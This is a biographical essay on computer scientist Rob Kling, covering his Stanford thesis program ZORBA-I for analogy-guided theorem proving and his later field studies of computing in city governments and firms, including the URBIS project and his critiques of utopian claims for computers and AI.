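# Rob Kling's career, from artificial intelligence research at Stanford to social informatics

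## Artificial intelligence research at Stanford, 1965–1973

Rob Kling (1944–2003) was an American computer scientist who began in artificial intelligence and spent most of his career studying what computers do in organizations and in society. He wrote his doctoral thesis at Stanford on a program that reasoned by analogy, taught at the University of Wisconsin–Madison in the early 1970s, and joined the University of California, Irvine, in 1973. There he and his colleagues studied how city governments, insurance companies and manufacturers used computers in practice, and their findings often conflicted with what vendors and enthusiasts had promised. In 1996 he moved to Indiana University, where he promoted the name "social informatics" for the study of information technologies in their social and institutional settings. In *Rob Kling*, an obituary for a journal of computing history, Haigh (2003)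 judged that people would remember Kling more for the institutions he built than for any one classic book.

### Education and first posts

Kling grew up in northern New Jersey and took his bachelor's degree at Columbia University in 1965. He took his master's degree in 1967, almost certainly at Stanford, although the obituaries differ on the university. Haigh gives Columbia. The notice in Stanford's alumni magazine, which opens Iacono, King and Kraemer's *Rob Kling* (2003), a set of memorial talks by three colleagues, gives "MS '67 (electrical engineering), PhD '71", the usual way for such a magazine to list its own university's degrees. Indiana University's *Rob Kling Passes Away May 15th, 2003* (2003) also places his graduate study at Stanford and gives both years. Kling had started work in California in 1966, which would have made a New York degree harder to complete in 1967.

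Accounts also differ on the field of Kling's doctorate, but a record from the time settles the question. *The First Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence Research at Stanford* (Earnest, 1973), the Stanford AI laboratory's report on its own work, lists his August 1971 thesis as a Ph.D. in Computer Science. The same list marks several other theses, including one from the same month, as electrical engineering, so it did not label every thesis computer science.

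From 1966 to 1971, Kling had a salaried job as a research engineer at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract research organization whose artificial intelligence group was separate from the university's laboratory. His thesis supervisor was Edward Feigenbaum, who led the university's work on DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of organic molecules from laboratory data. Feigenbaum's papers, now in the Stanford archives, show that Kling had his thesis topic by the spring of 1969. They include his three-page memo *Domains for Reasoning by Analogy* (1969), dated 4 April, and a 19-page draft from June, *An Information Processing Approach to Reasoning by Analogy* (1969). The finished thesis was 191 pages long.

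By the time it appeared, Kling had already left for the University of Wisconsin, where he spent 1970–71 as an assistant professor in the Mathematics Research Center and the next two years in the computer science department. In *Rob Kling and the Irvine School*, King (2004), a former student on the Irvine project who became a colleague, also credits him with important technical work besides his thesis, combining planning systems with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree.

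### Why a prover with more facts did worse

The thesis dealt with a practical failure in automated theorem proving. A theorem prover starts from axioms, statements taken as given, and searches for a chain of inferences from them to the theorem. The statements are built from predicates, names for properties and relations. For example, "is a group" is a predicate that applies to one thing, and "is the intersection of" is a predicate that relates three.

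Many theorem provers of the period relied on a single inference rule, resolution, which Alan Robinson had published in 1965. The program first rewrites every statement as a clause, a list of alternatives of which at least one must be true. "Every abelian group is a group" becomes "x is not an abelian group, or x is a group". Resolution then takes two clauses, one containing a statement that the other denies, removes the statement and its denial, and joins what remains into a new clause. For example, to combine the clause above with "G is an abelian group", the program substitutes G for x, removes the contradictory parts, and is left with "G is a group".

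To prove a theorem this way, the program adds the theorem's denial to the axioms and keeps resolving. If it reaches a clause with no alternatives left, the denial contradicts the axioms and the theorem holds. Robinson showed that whenever a theorem follows from the axioms, some sequence of resolutions will reach that empty clause.

The result sets no limit on how long the search may take, and the search grows quickly. Ten clauses make 45 possible pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Most pairs have nothing to cancel, but the rest yield new clauses, which can be paired with all the existing ones. Few of the new clauses are relevant to the theorem, but the program cannot identify those few, so it stores them all.

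Kling worked with QA3, a resolution prover that Cordell Green had built at SRI. The abstract of Kling's thesis, in the report that Earnest edited, states that when such a system draws on a large set of axioms, many more than the problem needs, it often makes so many irrelevant deductions that they fill its memory.

Kling's remedy was to reduce the set of axioms before the search began. The difficulty was choosing which axioms to keep without having seen the proof that would need them. In *Reasoning by Analogy as an Aid to Heuristic Theorem Proving*, Kling (1971) described this as a general problem, not limited to algebra. He wrote that a problem-solving program's performance "rapidly deteriorates" when it holds far more facts than any one problem needs.

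### ZORBA-I

Kling's program ZORBA-I, written in LISP for a PDP-10 computer, used analogy to choose axioms for a resolution theorem prover. Mathematicians often do something similar when they face a new theorem: they recall a similar one and ask what its proof relied on. The journal article *A Paradigm for Reasoning by Analogy* (Kling, 1971) describes the procedure in detail.

The user must give the program four things: the new theorem, an older theorem that the user considers similar, its proof, and a type label for each predicate. For instance, the labels record that "abelian group" and "commutative ring" both name algebraic structures, and that "intersection" names a relation among sets.

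Kling's example begins with a proved theorem about groups. A group is a set with one operation that behaves in certain regular ways, as addition does on the integers. In an abelian group, the order in which two elements are combined makes no difference. The theorem is that if two abelian groups have the same operation, their intersection (the set of elements they share) is also an abelian group. The new theorem is the same claim about commutative rings. A ring has two operations, like addition and multiplication, and in a commutative ring the order of multiplication makes no difference.

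The first part of the program, INITIAL-MAP, uses only the statements of the two theorems. Both have the same form: if A and B are structures of a certain kind, so is their intersection. INITIAL-MAP compares the predicates by position and type, pairing "intersection" with itself and "abelian group" with "commutative ring".

The analogy is still too incomplete to be useful, because the older proof depends on predicates that do not appear in its theorem, such as "group", and INITIAL-MAP has no counterparts for these. The second part of the program, EXTENDER, finds the missing counterparts by going through the axioms used in the older proof, starting from the pairs it already has.

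One of those axioms is "every abelian group is a group". The predicate "abelian group" already has a partner, "commutative ring", but "group" does not. EXTENDER replaces "abelian group" with "commutative ring" and searches the large set of axioms for a statement of the form "every commutative ring is an X", where X has the same type as "group". It finds "every commutative ring is a ring", adds that axiom to the list for the new proof, and pairs "group" with "ring".

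The new pair lets EXTENDER use more axioms from the older proof. It could not use an axiom relating "group" to another predicate while neither predicate had a partner. Now it can substitute "ring" for "group", search again, and perhaps pair the other predicate too. EXTENDER works through the older proof's axioms this way, and the counterparts it finds for them become the reduced set.

ZORBA-I then passes that set to QA3, which looks for a proof in the ordinary way. The analogy determines only which premises QA3 receives, not which inferences it makes or in what order. This is a modest use of analogy, but it can work even when the two proofs need different steps. Groups have one operation and rings have two, so a proof about groups will not translate line by line into a proof about rings, but the analogy can still identify the relevant facts. Because QA3 still has to derive the theorem from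 true axioms, a bad analogy could slow the search or prevent it from finding a proof, but could not lead to a false proof.

### Results, limits and later judgments

Kling tested ZORBA-I on parts of analogous theorems from abstract algebra. In the article, he called the results preliminary and said he believed ZORBA-I was the first system to work out an analogy and then use it to speed a problem solver's search. The companion paper makes a similar claim specifically for theorem proving.

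The thesis abstract, which Earnest reprints, is more cautious about the benefit. Kling's analysis showed that ZORBA-I could help in "many pragmatic cases" but might do harm in certain specially contrived ones. Harm could arise because Robinson's guarantee covers only the axioms that the prover has. If EXTENDER omits an axiom necessary for the proof, QA3 will search a small set that contains no proof, although the full set would have contained one. This risk was reasonable when the prover would have run out of memory on the full set anyway.

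A greater limitation in practice was that the user had to know that a useful older theorem existed and point the program to it. A trained person can do this easily in algebra, where many theorems about groups, rings and other structures run parallel. But much of the insight in using an analogy lies in noticing it, and ZORBA-I began only after the user had done so. The type labels also came from outside the program, and they determined which predicates it would consider matching. Because the tests covered only algebra, an unusually orderly branch of mathematics, they could not show how well the method would work elsewhere.

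Stanford's laboratory gave the work little prominence at the time. The short list of main accomplishments in the 1973 report leaves out ZORBA-I but includes a different resolution program, by David Luckham, which it calls "currently about the best theorem prover in existence". Later interest in ZORBA-I came from people interested in analogy. Miller's *Analogy and Mathematical Reasoning* (1982), a survey written at Edinburgh, opens its chapter on deduction by analogy with Kling's program and gives it about four pages, compared with some 26 for Douglas Lenat's AM, a program that proposed new mathematical concepts.

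Miller held that analogy was essential to any kind of discovery. He pointed out that researchers had barely studied how a program could determine what something new resembles, in what ways, and by how much. ZORBA-I could identify the ways, at least within algebra, but it did not determine what something new resembled or by how much, because the user supplied the resemblance.

The closest examination came five years later, also from Edinburgh. In *Finding and Using Analogies to Guide Mathematical Proof*, Owen (1987) rebuilt Kling's matching procedure and one by Munyer to find out why each fell short. He traced the faults to their rules of thumb and the way they applied them. He then wrote a matcher that applied such rules more flexibly and reported that it did better than both. He discussed EXTENDER separately, as an earlier solution to the problem of finding counterparts for the axioms in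 a known proof, and offered an improved solution.

Owen's examples show that ordinary mathematical analogies can be much looser than the one between abelian groups and commutative rings. ZORBA-I looked for a single counterpart for each predicate. A program that extended this rule to every symbol would have trouble with the theorems that the square root of 2 and the cube root of 2 are irrational, although they are obviously alike and have very similar proofs. Stated formally, the first theorem contains the number 2 twice, once for the kind of root and once for the number under it, while the second has 3 for the kind of root and 2 for the number under it. The symbol 2 therefore needs two counterparts. In another example, a rational number plus an irrational one is irrational, but the parallel theorem about multiplication holds only if the rational number is not zero. That condition has no counterpart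 in the theorem about addition, and it adds at least one step to the proof. Owen concluded that a useful system would have to tolerate both kinds of mismatch.

Owen also took more from the older proof than Kling had. His system used it to build a plan that guided the prover's choice of steps. He reported a dramatic reduction in search on problems that were easy for a person to see by analogy but enormous for unguided resolution. That result supports the idea behind ZORBA-I more than the program itself, since a solved problem does contain information that can make a similar one tractable, but a list of axioms is only part of that information. In 1987, Owen still described a system that would keep its own past solutions and draw on them as its experience grew as a long-term aim.

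### First writing on computers and society

According to his colleague King, Kling began writing about the social aspects of computer technology as early as 1967, while he was a graduate student. That was two years before the analogy memo in Feigenbaum's files and four years before the thesis. King was writing nearly four decades later and names no title from 1967, so the date rests on his account. If it is right, Kling was interested in both theorem proving and social questions for most of his time at Stanford, rather than turning to the second after finishing with the first.

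Haigh points out that others had published critiques of computing before Kling, and that many prominent computer specialists of the 1970s worried about privacy, databases and the effects of automation. Robert Boguslaw's *The New Utopians*, on system design and social change, came out in 1965, Gerald Weinberg's *The Psychology of Computer Programming* in 1971, and Ida Hoos's critique of systems analysis in public policy in 1972. It was less usual for a young computer scientist who had just finished a technical thesis to make such questions his main work. King describes Kling's training as entirely in electrical engineering and computer science; Kling taught himself the social sciences.

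King writes that Kling's interest in social issues widened at Wisconsin. *Towards a person-centered computer technology* (1973), a five-page paper Kling wrote for the annual conference of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society of computer scientists, reflects this interest. Its title emphasizes the person, whereas engineers more often focused on the machine. The title is also consistent with King's account that, when Kling left Wisconsin, he was concerned with how to improve the effects of computerization on people who used computers to do some other job.

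Neither Haigh nor King explains why Kling's interests shifted. Haigh records that they moved toward the role of computers in society and public policy, and King describes them as widening. By 1973, Kling was sure enough of this direction to negotiate for it. Before accepting the post at Irvine, he reached an agreement with Julian Feldman, chair of the university's Department of Information and Computer Science, that he could pursue the social aspects of computing as a member of a computer science faculty.

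## Field studies of computing at UC Irvine, from 1973

In 1973, according to Haigh, Kling used the freedom he had negotiated with Feldman to create a doctoral concentration in the computer science department called Computers, Organizations, Policy, and Society. He also found two collaborators elsewhere on the campus, which had opened in 1965. Kenneth Kraemer, who had trained as an architect and city planner, was one of the first scholars to study how government agencies used computers. James Danziger was a political scientist who had worked on local government finances.

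The group that formed around these three became known as the Irvine School. Iacono and colleagues describe its approach as critical and empirical. Its members distrusted broad claims about what computers would do for an organization, but accepted benefits they could verify. They also regarded the technical and social parts of a computer system as inseparable. Kling, who had the most technical training of the group, argued hardest for attention to the social part.

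### URBIS

The group's main project was URBIS, a study of how American cities managed their computers and what they got from them. Kraemer (2004), in *Rob Kling Remembered*, traces it to his work as a consultant on a $30 million federal program to help cities computerize. The program had picked six cities to build systems that others could copy. When Kraemer visited the cities that had lost the competition, he found that some were doing better with computers than the winners. He proposed studying why, but those running the program had little interest in research that might discredit it.

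The National Science Foundation (NSF) could not evaluate another agency's program, but it could pay for a broader survey of cities. Kraemer, Danziger and Kling used a planning grant to spend a summer and fall writing a proposal of about 200 pages. Kraemer wanted to measure management policies, such as whether a city centralized its computing. Danziger wanted to know who made the decisions and who benefited. Kling was interested in pressure at work, social status and users' role in designing systems, and he demanded "variable parity" for these topics, a joke on nuclear parity.

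The three planned to survey about 300 cities and to hire an outside organization for the work. NSF's reviewers told them to study around 50 cities instead, to do it themselves, and to spend much more time in the field, because so little was known about the subject. This suited Kling, who had already insisted on including case studies.

In the project's first stage, the team mailed questionnaires to the chief executives and computing managers of all 713 cities with more than 50,000 people and counties with more than 100,000. Kraemer and King (1977), in *An Analytical Overview of Urban Information Systems in the United States*, give a response rate of about 75 percent. In the second stage, the researchers visited 40 cities, somewhat fewer than the reviewers had suggested.

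They did not choose those 40 at random. Some policies of interest, such as charging departments for computer time, were rare, and a small random sample would probably have missed them. Others usually occurred together, which would have made their effects hard to separate. Kraemer, Danziger and colleagues (1976), in *A future cities survey research design for policy analysis*, explain the solution, which came from the statistician Alexander Mood. The team scored each city as high or low on six points:

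- how much of its work it had automated
- how sophisticated its computer system was
- how far it had integrated its computing
- how much users took part in design
- how far it had decentralized computing
- whether it charged departments for the service

Six high-or-low scores give 2⁶, or 64, possible combinations. From 310 cities with at least 12 computer applications each, the team chose 40 spread across these combinations, aiming for 20 high and 20 low cities on every policy. When no city had a particular combination, they used the closest match. The sample was more varied than American cities as a whole, which made the effect of a policy easier to detect but meant that a simple average over the 40 would not describe the typical city. The team acknowledged that, because cities had chosen their own policies, a policy that seemed to work well might only have been common in cities that were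 well run for other reasons.

In each city, the researchers planned to collect questionnaires from about 50 people, conduct interviews, gather documents and look at the printouts staff used. That would total about 2,000 respondents, much closer to Kraemer's later figure of some 2,500 city staff than to King's figure of more than 5,000 end users. King describes a project lasting more than 15 years, so his total may include a second round of research that other investigators carried out between 1985 and 1990.

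### Riverville

In the fall of 1974, while the team was still developing its questionnaires, Kling visited Chattanooga, Tennessee, to examine a welfare information system that the press had praised for several years. In *Automating a service bureaucracy*, Kling (1977) called the city Riverville. He published a later version of the case in *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing journal, in 1978.

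Riverville had 170,000 people, and about a fifth of its families lived below the poverty line. Some 150 public and private agencies offered them help with rent, medical care, job training and other needs. A family with several problems might have to visit several agencies, each with its own forms and files. The Urban Management Information System, or UMIS, was supposed to connect the agencies. Staff at five neighborhood centers would register clients, work out which programs could help them, and refer them to the right agencies. The agencies would then report every service they provided on cards, and clerks would add the information to a central record. In principle, this would keep clients from getting lost between offices and agencies from having to collect the same information.

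City hall wanted the system partly because the mayor elected in 1971 had difficulty finding out what the city's welfare money bought. The record-keeping system even covered rat control, counting each rat killed as a client served. When a report showed that the program had killed 500 rats, the mayor compared the expense to the price of steak.

Kling found that managers benefited most. They received monthly counts of clients and services that clerks had previously spent days compiling, if anyone compiled them. The head of the city's transportation service, which drove poor residents to appointments, used the reports to see which destinations the poorest clients visited most, and gave those trips priority. In one neighborhood center, someone posted each counselor's caseload in a corridor. The director thought this encouraged healthy competition, but admitted that staff usually competed over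 the number of clients they saw rather than the service they gave.

Caseworkers had much less use for UMIS. Its records might show that a client had received counseling, but not what the problem was or whether the counseling had helped. More detailed notes would have been useful, but staff considered them too confidential for a shared system. Caseworkers therefore kept their own files, and for them UMIS was mostly another form to fill in. Some forms were unreliable. One agency head discovered that her typist was recorded as having done several intake interviews, because a rushed employee at a neighborhood center had entered worker numbers at random to finish a batch of forms.

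Other agencies would not take part. The state welfare department received about a fifth of the centers' referrals but refused to return the forms. It already had a computer system, with reporting rules for all its offices. To join UMIS, the Riverville office would have had to keep some records twice, use different rules from the other offices, or persuade the whole state to change. Small private agencies, some of which depended on volunteers, lacked the time for the paperwork and had few enough clients to manage by hand.

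According to King, UMIS did what its designers had specified, but social workers seldom used it because integration threatened their agencies' independence, and the agencies could protect themselves by ignoring it. Kling's report supports much of this but describes a more mixed outcome. UMIS held records on 42,000 people, and managers and intake staff used it regularly. Some agencies stayed out for practical reasons that had little to do with independence. The system also did not achieve everything its sponsors had promised. Kling could find no specific performance targets, so a one percent cut in duplicate records would have met the goal as well as a 90 percent cut.

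Clients could still get lost, sometimes because of rules that no computer could fix. One family went to a church-supported agency that served only a small district. The agency found them a home outside the district and so could no longer help them. When their caseworker asked the neighborhood center for another referral, the center declined, because its records showed that an agency had already dealt with the family.

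The agencies had become better coordinated since the 1960s, but Kling doubted that UMIS deserved most of the credit. In 1972, the mayor had put all but one of the city-supported agencies under a single administration, where they could share accounting and personnel services. UMIS worked best among these agencies, whose managers had to answer to city hall.

Kling also noticed an effect of UMIS that its designers had not advertised. The transportation director told him that federal auditors used to assume his handwritten counts were inflated, but accepted the same kind of figures as a starting point once they came from a computer. Kling saw no reason to think the computer's figures were more accurate, since people still entered the data by hand. The main finding in the abstract of his later technical report on the case, *Automated welfare client-tracking and service integration*, is that UMIS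 did more to make agencies attractive to their funders than to make them efficient.

This was a bold conclusion to draw from a two-day visit to Riverville. Kling found no records of how well the agencies had worked before UMIS, and he warned that he could only guess which of his examples were typical. The case shows how such a system could disappoint, but not how often this happened elsewhere.

Kling built his paper around the contrast between IBM's glowing published brief about the Chattanooga system and what he saw there. Kraemer recalls that two industry members of the project's national advisory committee considered the paper an attack on the computer industry, and on IBM in particular, and threatened to resign unless the team changed it. Kling removed the openly critical language, though Kraemer insists that this changed the paper's style and not its substance. The January 1977 version,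 which may or may not include those changes, conceals the manufacturer's name but still describes its sales pitch as "an electronic utopia".

### Surveys and interviews

In Riverville, Kling confirmed his suspicion that people's general statements about computers were a poor guide to their experience. The chief executives who answered the first URBIS survey were uniformly positive about computing, but Kling thought they knew too little about daily operations and were repeating what they had read. City staff who used the systems also gave favorable answers, and he explained these the same way, although the staff could hardly have been unaware of their own work.

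Instead, Kling questioned people closely. If someone said that computers were very helpful, he would ask how they helped, how they affected relations with other people, and whether they caused any problems. Kraemer, who sat in on some of these interviews, felt at first that Kling was "badgering the witness". He later decided that Kling was trying to get past stock answers, but he could not tell how the people being questioned had felt about the interviews.

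A later field study partly supports Kling's suspicion. Suzanne Iacono, who worked with him in the 1980s, remembers visiting a manufacturer they called PRINTCO, which had bought a new system for planning its supplies of materials. She and Kling asked many employees what the company had gained from it. Iacono and colleagues report that nobody knew, but everybody assumed somebody else did, because otherwise the company would not have spent the money. A survey that asked only whether the system was worthwhile could easily have recorded this assumption as approval.

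This justifies asking for details but does not make the answers to Kling's follow-up questions more accurate. Most people can think of a problem if an interviewer keeps asking for one, and some will exaggerate it to satisfy him. A fair test would have been to press people who disliked computers just as hard for benefits, or to have different interviewers question the same people. None of the colleagues' recollections mentions such a test.

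In the COMPUS project, which began in the late 1970s, Kling interviewed computer users and later wrote a questionnaire for a large number of them in a few organizations. He was disturbed that the answers varied much less than his interviews had led him to expect. To draw out stronger opinions, he labeled the ends of some scales "YES! YES! YES!" and "NO! NO! NO!", but Kraemer says few of these devices worked well. It remained unclear whether the respondents were hiding their frustrations, as Kling believed, or whether most of them were fairly satisfied.

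His best answer to the objection was to check what people told him against other evidence. In Riverville, he could compare the claim that UMIS tracked every client with the list of agencies that refused to send in forms. That comparison did not depend on people's attitudes to computers or on how hard he had pressed them. In *On Rob Kling*, Robbin and Day, two colleagues from Indiana, note that he criticized both quantitative and qualitative research on computing and wanted both to be more rigorous.

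### Reinforcement politics

In their 1982 book *Computers and Politics*, Danziger, William Dutton, Kling and Kraemer of the URBIS team argued that computing tends to strengthen whichever groups already dominate a government, an effect they called reinforcement politics. This contradicted many observers in the 1970s, who expected that as cities came to depend on complicated information systems, the experts who understood them would gain influence at the expense of elected politicians.

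When a city acquires a computer system, someone has to approve the money, decide which department comes first and choose what information the system will produce. According to the theory of reinforcement politics, people with power usually control these decisions, or the committees that make them, so the finished system tends to serve their purposes. Experts may run the computers without deciding what the computers are for. If experts were taking over, they should gain influence in every heavily computerized city. If reinforcement politics is right, the winners should vary, with a mayor gaining influence in one city and a professional manager or a strong department in another.

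Riverville fits this pattern. The mayor gained a better view of agencies he already controlled, while the state welfare department was strong enough to refuse. Kling remarked that information without administrative authority was a weak way to bring agencies together.

The broader evidence came from URBIS. In *The Political Character of Computerization in Service Organizations*, Kraemer and Kling examined what American local governments had invested in to see whether computers were bringing new services and spreading benefits more fairly, or serving political elites and preserving the existing distribution. The investments supported the second view. In *Automated Information Systems and Urban Decision Making*, Kraemer, Danziger and Dutton found that some types of decision-makers in the 40 cities considered the systems significantly useful, which suggests that the benefits did not reach everyone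 in government equally.

The evidence against the rise of the experts is stronger than the evidence for reinforcement in the full sense. If computer specialists had been displacing politicians, researchers who interviewed both groups in 40 city halls would probably have noticed. But reinforcement means that the powerful became more powerful, and the researchers could not measure that change directly because they visited each city only once. They also left out ordinary residents. Kraemer and colleagues chose to measure effects inside government and said that this would not capture social justice or the quality of life in the community. Their data are therefore better evidence of which officials benefited from a system than of whether poor neighborhoods lost by it.

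### The web of computing

Between 1979 and 1982, Kling and his doctoral student Walt Scacchi developed a general explanation of why computer systems often disappointed their buyers. Kling and Scacchi (1982) criticized what they called discrete-entity analysis, which treats a computer system as a separate tool whose benefits follow from its technical features. They noted that careful studies, including the one in Riverville, had often found that the expected benefits "do not materialize easily".

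They first proposed thinking of computing as a package that included hardware and software, the technicians who kept them running, the procedures people followed, the work itself and the institutions around it. The later term, "the web of computing", emphasized how these parts depended on one another. Robbin and Day trace both metaphors to symbolic interactionism, a school of sociology that studies how people create and maintain social order through their everyday interactions.

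Considered as a separate tool, UMIS was a program on the city's mainframe, with terminals in three of the neighborhood centers. But it was useless without the cards, which someone had to collect from around the city and clerks had to type in. The city used these jobs to train unskilled workers, who moved on once they could type well, and the temporary grant that paid the staff was about to run out. A decision about job training therefore affected the accuracy of the welfare records, though no one designing the database would have thought to consider it.

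The web also extended well beyond Riverville. Federal rules required caseworkers to check every six months whether families on one welfare program were still eligible, which took a good deal of staff time. Kling observed that changing this schedule would affect the paperwork more than any change to the design of UMIS.

It is hard to decide what such a broad view should leave out. Almost anything can affect a computer system, and a theory that includes everything can explain any failure after the fact. The idea is most useful when researchers name particular dependencies in advance, so that others can check whether they mattered.

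### The Ada forecast

In 1976, Kling and Scacchi attended an early research meeting about what became Ada, a common programming language for the US Department of Defense. They thought that the plan, though it seemed sensible, rested on a mistake similar to the one behind UMIS. Academic computer scientists were doing most of the design, but the language was meant for programmers at defense contractors, who wrote weapons software under very different conditions. In a 1979 paper, Kling and Scacchi predicted that the project would probably run into serious difficulties because its leaders misunderstood the working world they hoped to change.

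King writes that the department adopted Ada but that, as predicted, the language fell far short of its goals, largely for the reasons Kling and Scacchi had given. King was a close colleague of both men, and he gives no figures for Ada's use and does not say which goals it missed. His explanation for the shortfall needs more evidence than the shortfall itself. Large military software projects often run into trouble, and a new language can struggle because its tools are expensive or arrive late, however well its designers understand programmers. Contractors' own records would provide stronger support for the forecast if they showed that firms avoided Ada because their staff, existing programs and working methods depended on older languages.

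## Criticism of claims made for computers and AI, 1980–1996

### Comparing explanations

When Kling began studying computers and society, most writing on the subject was speculation or advice. Robbin, Lamb and colleagues (2006), in *As We May Remember*, attribute this partly to a shortage of systems to study. By the end of the 1970s, the URBIS team and other researchers had done enough fieldwork for Kling to ask how well the usual theories of computing fitted the evidence. He did so in "Social Analyses of Computing", a 50-page article published in March 1980 in *Computing Surveys*, a journal of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). In his talk in Iacono and colleagues, Kraemer calls it a classic and possibly Kling's most cited article. In a later addendum, *Theoretical perspective in social analyses of computerization*, Kling counted more than 200 scholarly books and articles published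 on the subject since he wrote the 1980 article.

Kraemer traces the article's method to Graham Allison, a political scientist whose book on the Cuban missile crisis explained the same events using several theories of how governments act. Kling sorted studies of computing into six theoretical perspectives, grouped into two families that he called systems rationalism and segmented institutionalism. Systems rationalists assume that people in an organization largely agree on its goals, and they judge a computer system by how efficiently it serves those goals. Segmented institutionalists assume that groups within the organization want different things, so a system may help one group at another's expense.

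Kling and Suzanne Iacono later applied this kind of comparison to a complex computerized inventory control system. They wrote up the case and then searched it for episodes that supported or undermined each of three explanations: rational decision-making, partisan politics, and drift, in which a system develops without anyone directing it.

Researchers need different evidence to test the rational and political explanations. If managers chose an inventory system rationally, they should have identified a problem, such as parts running out, compared ways of solving it, and checked later whether shortages fell. If politics explains the choice, the system's sponsors should have gained something, perhaps control over what other departments could order, and should have had to overcome or sidestep objections. Both explanations can be partly right, since a system may reduce shortages and also give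 one department more control. According to Robbin and Day, Kling and Iacono argued in 1984 that computing developed through a political process in which key people built support and quieted opposition.

Robbin and Day stress that Kling never rejected the rational theories outright. He thought the evidence did not justify their dominance in research, but he used them when they explained his findings. Comparing several theories makes it harder to fit every fact to a favorite one, but a researcher with six theories can nearly always find one that fits. The comparison tests the theories only if the researcher says beforehand what evidence would count against each.

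The article drew a sharp response from John McCarthy, who had given artificial intelligence its name and founded Stanford's AI laboratory. In his October 1980 notes, *Social Consequences of Computer Technology* (McCarthy, 1980), he quoted one sentence in which Kling doubted that the public would be best served by "rapid development of a poorly understood technology", and another in which Kling feared that people would make "inappropriate commitments" before anyone had learned much about computing's subtler, long-term effects. McCarthy replied that nobody understands the long-term consequences of any action, and that society has no better method than letting people and organizations decide for themselves. He illustrated this by rewriting Kling's second sentence as a warning about eating ice cream.

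The comparison with choosing ice cream fails because people eat the ice cream they choose, whereas the caseworkers in Riverville who filled in forms for the city's welfare system had not chosen that system. An organization's decision can suit its managers while burdening other people.

McCarthy made a better argument elsewhere in the notes. He thought the main effects of computers would depend on how people used the opportunities computers offered, a view quite close to Kling's own. But he added that any analysis would be incomplete, because the analyst could not foresee what other people would invent. This is a serious problem for research based on fieldwork, which can only record the uses people have already found.

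### PRINTCO and computerization movements

McCarthy assumed that organizations could judge what was good for them. Kling and Iacono found reason to doubt this at PRINTCO, the manufacturer whose staff all assumed that a colleague knew what its new planning system was worth. The system was material requirements planning software, which uses the production schedule to work out which parts a factory will need and when. Its benefits, such as fewer shortages and smaller stocks, should have been fairly easy to measure.

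Iacono and Kling concluded that the staff had accepted what they read in professional magazines or heard from vendors and consultants. In a publication written with colleagues, Iacono remembers this as one of the first times she and Kling recognized how far people's talk about a technology could differ from its use or its value to them. The interviews suggest that the employees' confidence came from outside the company, but they do not show that the system was a waste of money, since it may have saved more than it cost without anyone measuring the savings.

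Kling and Iacono offered an account of where such confidence came from in "The Mobilization of Support for Computerization", published in the sociology journal *Social Problems* in 1988. Sociologists had long studied social movements, in which loosely connected groups campaign for a change in society. Kling and Iacono argued that computing had movements too, and discussed five: urban information systems, office automation, artificial intelligence, computer-based education and personal computing. Vendors had an obvious interest in promoting these, but the paper concentrated on advocates who did not work for the computer industry. It attributed five beliefs to them:

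- Computers are central to creating a better world.
- Improved computers can reform society further.
- More computing is better than less, and there is no limit to where it is appropriate.
- Nobody loses from computerization.
- Uncooperative people are the main obstacle to its benefits.

The fourth belief conflicts with the URBIS team's finding that computing tended to strengthen groups already in power. The fifth makes the others hard to disprove. If caseworkers ignore a computerized welfare system, an advocate can blame them and recommend more training without asking whether the system is useful to them.

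According to Iacono, these beliefs spread when governments and universities make a technology seem legitimate and the media then popularize it. A later collection is based largely on the 1988 paper. A review of it in the web magazine Ariadne adds that organizations often adopt the technology after such a campaign, but that the original vision can be hard to recognize in what they get.

An organization might buy computers without calculating costs and benefits because its managers associate computers with efficiency and progress, as Haigh puts it, or fear that the organization will look backward without them. Kling and Iacono thought that many organizations were acquiring equipment much faster than they were learning to organize a good working life around it. The keenest advocates, however, complained that computerization was too slow.

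Even so, a company can make a sensible purchase without doing its own calculation. If several competitors have installed similar systems and kept them, their experience is evidence, and copying them may be cheaper than a study. A movement's enthusiasts can also be right. Personal computing was one of the five movements, and millions of people went on to find personal computers useful. To show that advocacy rather than experience drove purchases, researchers would need to compare organizations that had heard similar promises but had different information about results. One company whose staff could not name a benefit is a good reason to do that research, but is not enough evidence on its own.

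### Artificial intelligence

By including AI among the five movements, Kling and Iacono made a claim about how its advocates gained support. The claim did not depend on whether AI programs worked. Han, Gstrein and colleagues used the same idea in *Every wave carries a sense of déjà vu* (2025) to examine the recent push to adopt AI.

Kling was interested in the subject long before the 1988 paper. In 1973, two years after his thesis, he published the six-page *Notes on the social impacts of artificial intelligence* (Kling, 1973) in the newsletter of the ACM's special interest group on AI. He published more detailed criticism two decades later in *Reading "All About" Computerization* (Kling, 1994). Its targets included Edward Feigenbaum, who had supervised his thesis.

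In 1983, Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, a book about Japan's national AI program. They had high hopes for expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists, and speculated about uses of AI in medicine, library searches, the home and the care of elderly people. The book ended with Adam Smith's vision of a "universal opulent society", in which plenty would free people from dependence.

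Kling objected that claims made for computers and AI described how these technologies might work under ideal conditions and left out the conditions in which people would probably use them. A medical expert system might give excellent advice and still fail if nobody had time to enter the patient's history or doctors had no reason to consult it.

Kling made a similar complaint about John Sculley, the former chairman of Apple. Sculley had predicted that AI, simulation and hypermedia (linked text, pictures and sound) would transform American education, much as he thought printing had brought about the Renaissance. Kling replied that Sculley had described a bloody period of conflict with the Church as a peaceful change brought about by a machine. If the history was wrong, it gave no reason to expect schools to change easily.

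These criticisms concern the people and organizations that would use AI. Kling did not warn in any of them that machines might surpass human intelligence or escape human control.

### Utopian and anti-utopian writing

The criticism of Feigenbaum and McCorduck was part of a broader argument about how people write about computers. Kling had circulated an earlier version of the argument at Irvine in August 1990 as *Reading "all about" computerization* (Kling, 1990). He argued that even nonfiction about computers followed genre conventions that limited what an author could say, just as the conventions of romantic comedy leave little room for boredom.

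Kling used "technological utopianism" to describe writing in which a particular technology is the key to a better society, and called writing anti-utopian when the technology is the key to a worse one.

One of Kling's examples was a 1989 magazine review of office software that scheduled meetings by checking everyone's electronic calendar. The reviewer, Frank Derfler, recognized that the software was useless unless people kept their calendars current. He treated this as a design problem and recommended a calendar that users could open while running another program. Jonathan Grudin, a researcher whose work Kling preferred, asked who would do the updating. Managers called most of the meetings and often had secretaries to maintain their calendars. Professionals without secretaries would have to do extra work, largely for the managers' convenience.

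Kling also objected to the name of the research field that dealt with such software, "computer-supported cooperative work". The name implied that people who worked together were cooperating, and so left out competition, conflict and coercion.

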